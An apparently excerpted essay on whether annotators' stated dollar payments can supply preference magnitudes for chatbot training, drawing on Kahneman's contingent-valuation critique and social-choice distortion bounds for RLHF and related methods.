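Economists estimate the economic value of things that nobody sells, such as the survival of a species, by asking people what they would pay for them. In their 1999 paper, Kahneman and colleagues argued that economists who use this method, called contingent valuation, misinterpret the answers. In their view, people have an attitude, a degree of liking or disliking, which they can express as a rating, a donation or a jury award, and stating it in dollars does not give it the properties of an economic preference.

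The amount people say they would pay should depend sensibly on how much of something they get. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, different groups said what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues think people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and express their feeling about that image, which hardly depends on the number of birds.

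Some studies found a stronger response to quantity. When the risk from chlorinated drinking water was 600 times higher, people offered four times as much to reduce it ($15.23 against $3.78). This corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.22. If annotators' payments were equally compressed, they would pay only about 1.4 times as much for a 5-unit improvement as for a 1-unit improvement. A would then beat B in case 1 by 2 to 1.4, although B is the better model. Adding more annotators would not help if they all compressed their payments similarly.

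For a chatbot, the relevant quantity might be how many people an error would harm. Whitfill and Slocum ask each annotator what they would pay for one answer, which doesn't prompt them to consider how many users will ask something similar. Developers would have to add that information themselves, for example by weighting common prompts more heavily.

Dollar answers also contained less information about the items than ratings did. Kahneman and colleagues report a study in which visitors to a San Francisco museum judged 37 public issues. Differences between the issues explained 16 per cent of the variation in importance ratings but only 4 per cent of the variation in payments. Taking logarithms of the payments raised the 4 per cent to 8, a much smaller improvement than for jury awards, and ranking each person's payments raised it to 23. Averages for each issue agreed more closely, with a rank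 correlation of 0.76 between payments and importance. The researchers saw no reason to believe that dollar answers contain useful information that people could not give more simply and accurately in another way.

Their evidence comes from hypothetical questions about public issues, and they acknowledged that people might behave more as the economic model predicts when decisions have real consequences. Paying for a better chatbot answer is more like an ordinary purchase than paying to save a species, but the annotators' payments were hypothetical too.

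### What the payments can test

Unlike a juror, each annotator in CardinalPrefs valued about 5,000 items on average. This lets developers estimate each person's scale and may also make people more sensitive to quantity. Kahneman and colleagues found that people take more account of quantity when it varies from one item to the next, because they can then tell which amounts are large. But people tend to add to their valuation for a larger quantity when they should multiply it. In one study, people diverted money from a general environmental fund to help species whose numbers had fallen. A steeper decline raised the contribution by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species.

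Only the pairs that several annotators valued can show whether dividing each annotator's payments by their standard deviation makes the payments similar. Researchers could correlate the scaled payments across annotators and check whether using logarithms or ranks instead produces better agreement. Testing sensitivity to quantity would require new pairs with the same error but different stakes.

Market prices might also give annotators a common reference. People buy chatbot subscriptions, and they pay tutors and editors for help that a chatbot can give. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model. A subscription is closer to a familiar purchase than an improvement to a single answer is, although this question was also hypothetical. But a familiar price can act as an anchor, as $5 and $400 did in the seabird study, and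 lead annotators to agree on the wrong value.

CardinalPrefs contains no purchases, so researchers cannot use it to test whether stated payments predict spending. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments were not very different, while Kahneman and colleagues cite studies in which people substantially overstated what they would pay. Scaling removes the error if annotators exaggerate every payment by the same factor, but not if they exaggerate more for topics that sound important. Researchers may be able to use the dataset to test whether dollars work better than an arbitrary reference, if they can identify which annotators valued improvements against a reference worth 1.

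A third defence is that noisy magnitudes may be better than none once training averages over many pairs. The experiment with three prompts supports this for one person's payments. For the whole dataset, Whitfill and Slocum report that a model trained on payments predicted new payments with 56 per cent lower squared error than one trained on choices. But a model trained on payments also learns their typical size, which could lower the error even if annotators assigned the sums at random.

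A stronger test would keep every choice but shuffle each annotator's dollar amounts among the pairs that person judged, as Kaufmann and colleagues did with response times. If CDPO did just as well with the shuffled amounts, the real ones would add nothing. This control would also separate the effect of the amounts from that of the squared loss, which the existing comparison with DPO does not do.

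Payments are probably most reliable when one answer is clearly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often have no settled view on open-ended or value-laden questions and may answer anyway to be cooperative, but it accepts that clear differences in quality usually produce stable preferences. The lack of a settled view is also a problem for comparisons, because a forced choice counts as a full win for one answer even when the annotator has no real preference. An annotator asked for a payment can at least name an amount near zero.

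### How much order alone can lose

The impossibility result shows that developers can end up with the wrong model, but not how much worse it can be. Social choice theory, the study of voting and other group decisions, measures this loss as distortion:

distortion = best possible average utility / average utility of the chosen option

Utility is how much an option is worth to a person. A method's distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best possible average, and 2 means that it can achieve as little as half of it.

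Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply this to users with different preferences. Each user values every answer between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of a choice are c times the difference in utility, where c measures how consistently people choose. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c / 2) × (1 + e^−c) / (1 − e^−c)

even with unlimited users and very many possible answers. If people choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1 per cent of the time, c is 4.60 and the limit is 2.34. In the worst case, any method then achieves at most about 43 per cent of the best average utility.

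The loss arises when a minority's strong preference conflicts with a majority's weak one. Suppose that 19 per cent of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while 81 per cent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, but the majority's preference is so slight that it chooses against A only about 61 per cent of the time. The votes between A and any other answer therefore split roughly evenly, although A's average utility is 0.19 and that of each other answer is 0.08.

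This calculation requires a true zero and a common unit for everyone's utility. Adding 1 to every utility would not change any choice, but it would lower the ratio from about 2.3 to 1.1. The bound is therefore meaningful only if developers can say what a worthless answer is and compare one user's gain with another's.

Gölz and colleagues also found that some of the loss depends on how training uses the comparisons. If the language model can change freely, the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has a distortion of more than 2.34 but at most about 5.5 when c = 4.60. If the model has to stay close to its original version, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with c. This can happen when annotators mostly compare answers with one that the language model rarely writes. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but misorders the answers the language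 model does write.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a model that wins at least half of its comparisons with any permitted alternative. The method achieves the limit of 2.34 in every setting studied, using the same kind of data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise treats distortion as depending jointly on the feedback, how developers combine it, and which models they can choose from.

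Gölz and colleagues did not determine how large RLHF's distortion is when annotators compare answers drawn from the original language model. Drawing the answers this way would rule out the mismatch in their exponential example.

Comparisons can lose information even if people never disagree. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) assume unlimited, error-free comparisons and a language model that cannot always tell which strategy suits a question. The model therefore has to use the same strategy for many questions, much as a district has to elect one candidate for many voters. The worst-case distortion of any method that learns only from order then grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies.

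The strategies most at risk help a lot on a few questions and do slightly worse on many. Checking one's work, for example, wastes time on easy problems but prevents mistakes on hard ones. Zhao and colleagues took 50 reasoning and mathematics questions and found two correct answers to each, one of which went back to check or revise earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, usually preferred the more direct answer. That is reasonable when both answers are correct, but training on such choices discourages checking, which would help on other questions.

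Zhao and colleagues also doubt that chance variation in people's choices can reveal the missing magnitudes. Developers would need to know how the variation relates to preference strength, and even that may not be enough. In one version of the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing an answer is its utility divided by the sum of both answers' utilities. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 therefore produce the same 75 per cent preference as utilities of 0.09 and 0.03, although the first gap is ten times as large.

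A few numerical judgments can supply much of the information about magnitude that rankings leave out. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps distortion below a fixed limit for any number of strategies. The number of numerical judgments it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Annotators might flag especially bad answers or state the size of selected preferences, so developers would not need a dollar amount for every pair. But the guarantee assumes that the numbers reflect true utility, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to collect and calibrate them.
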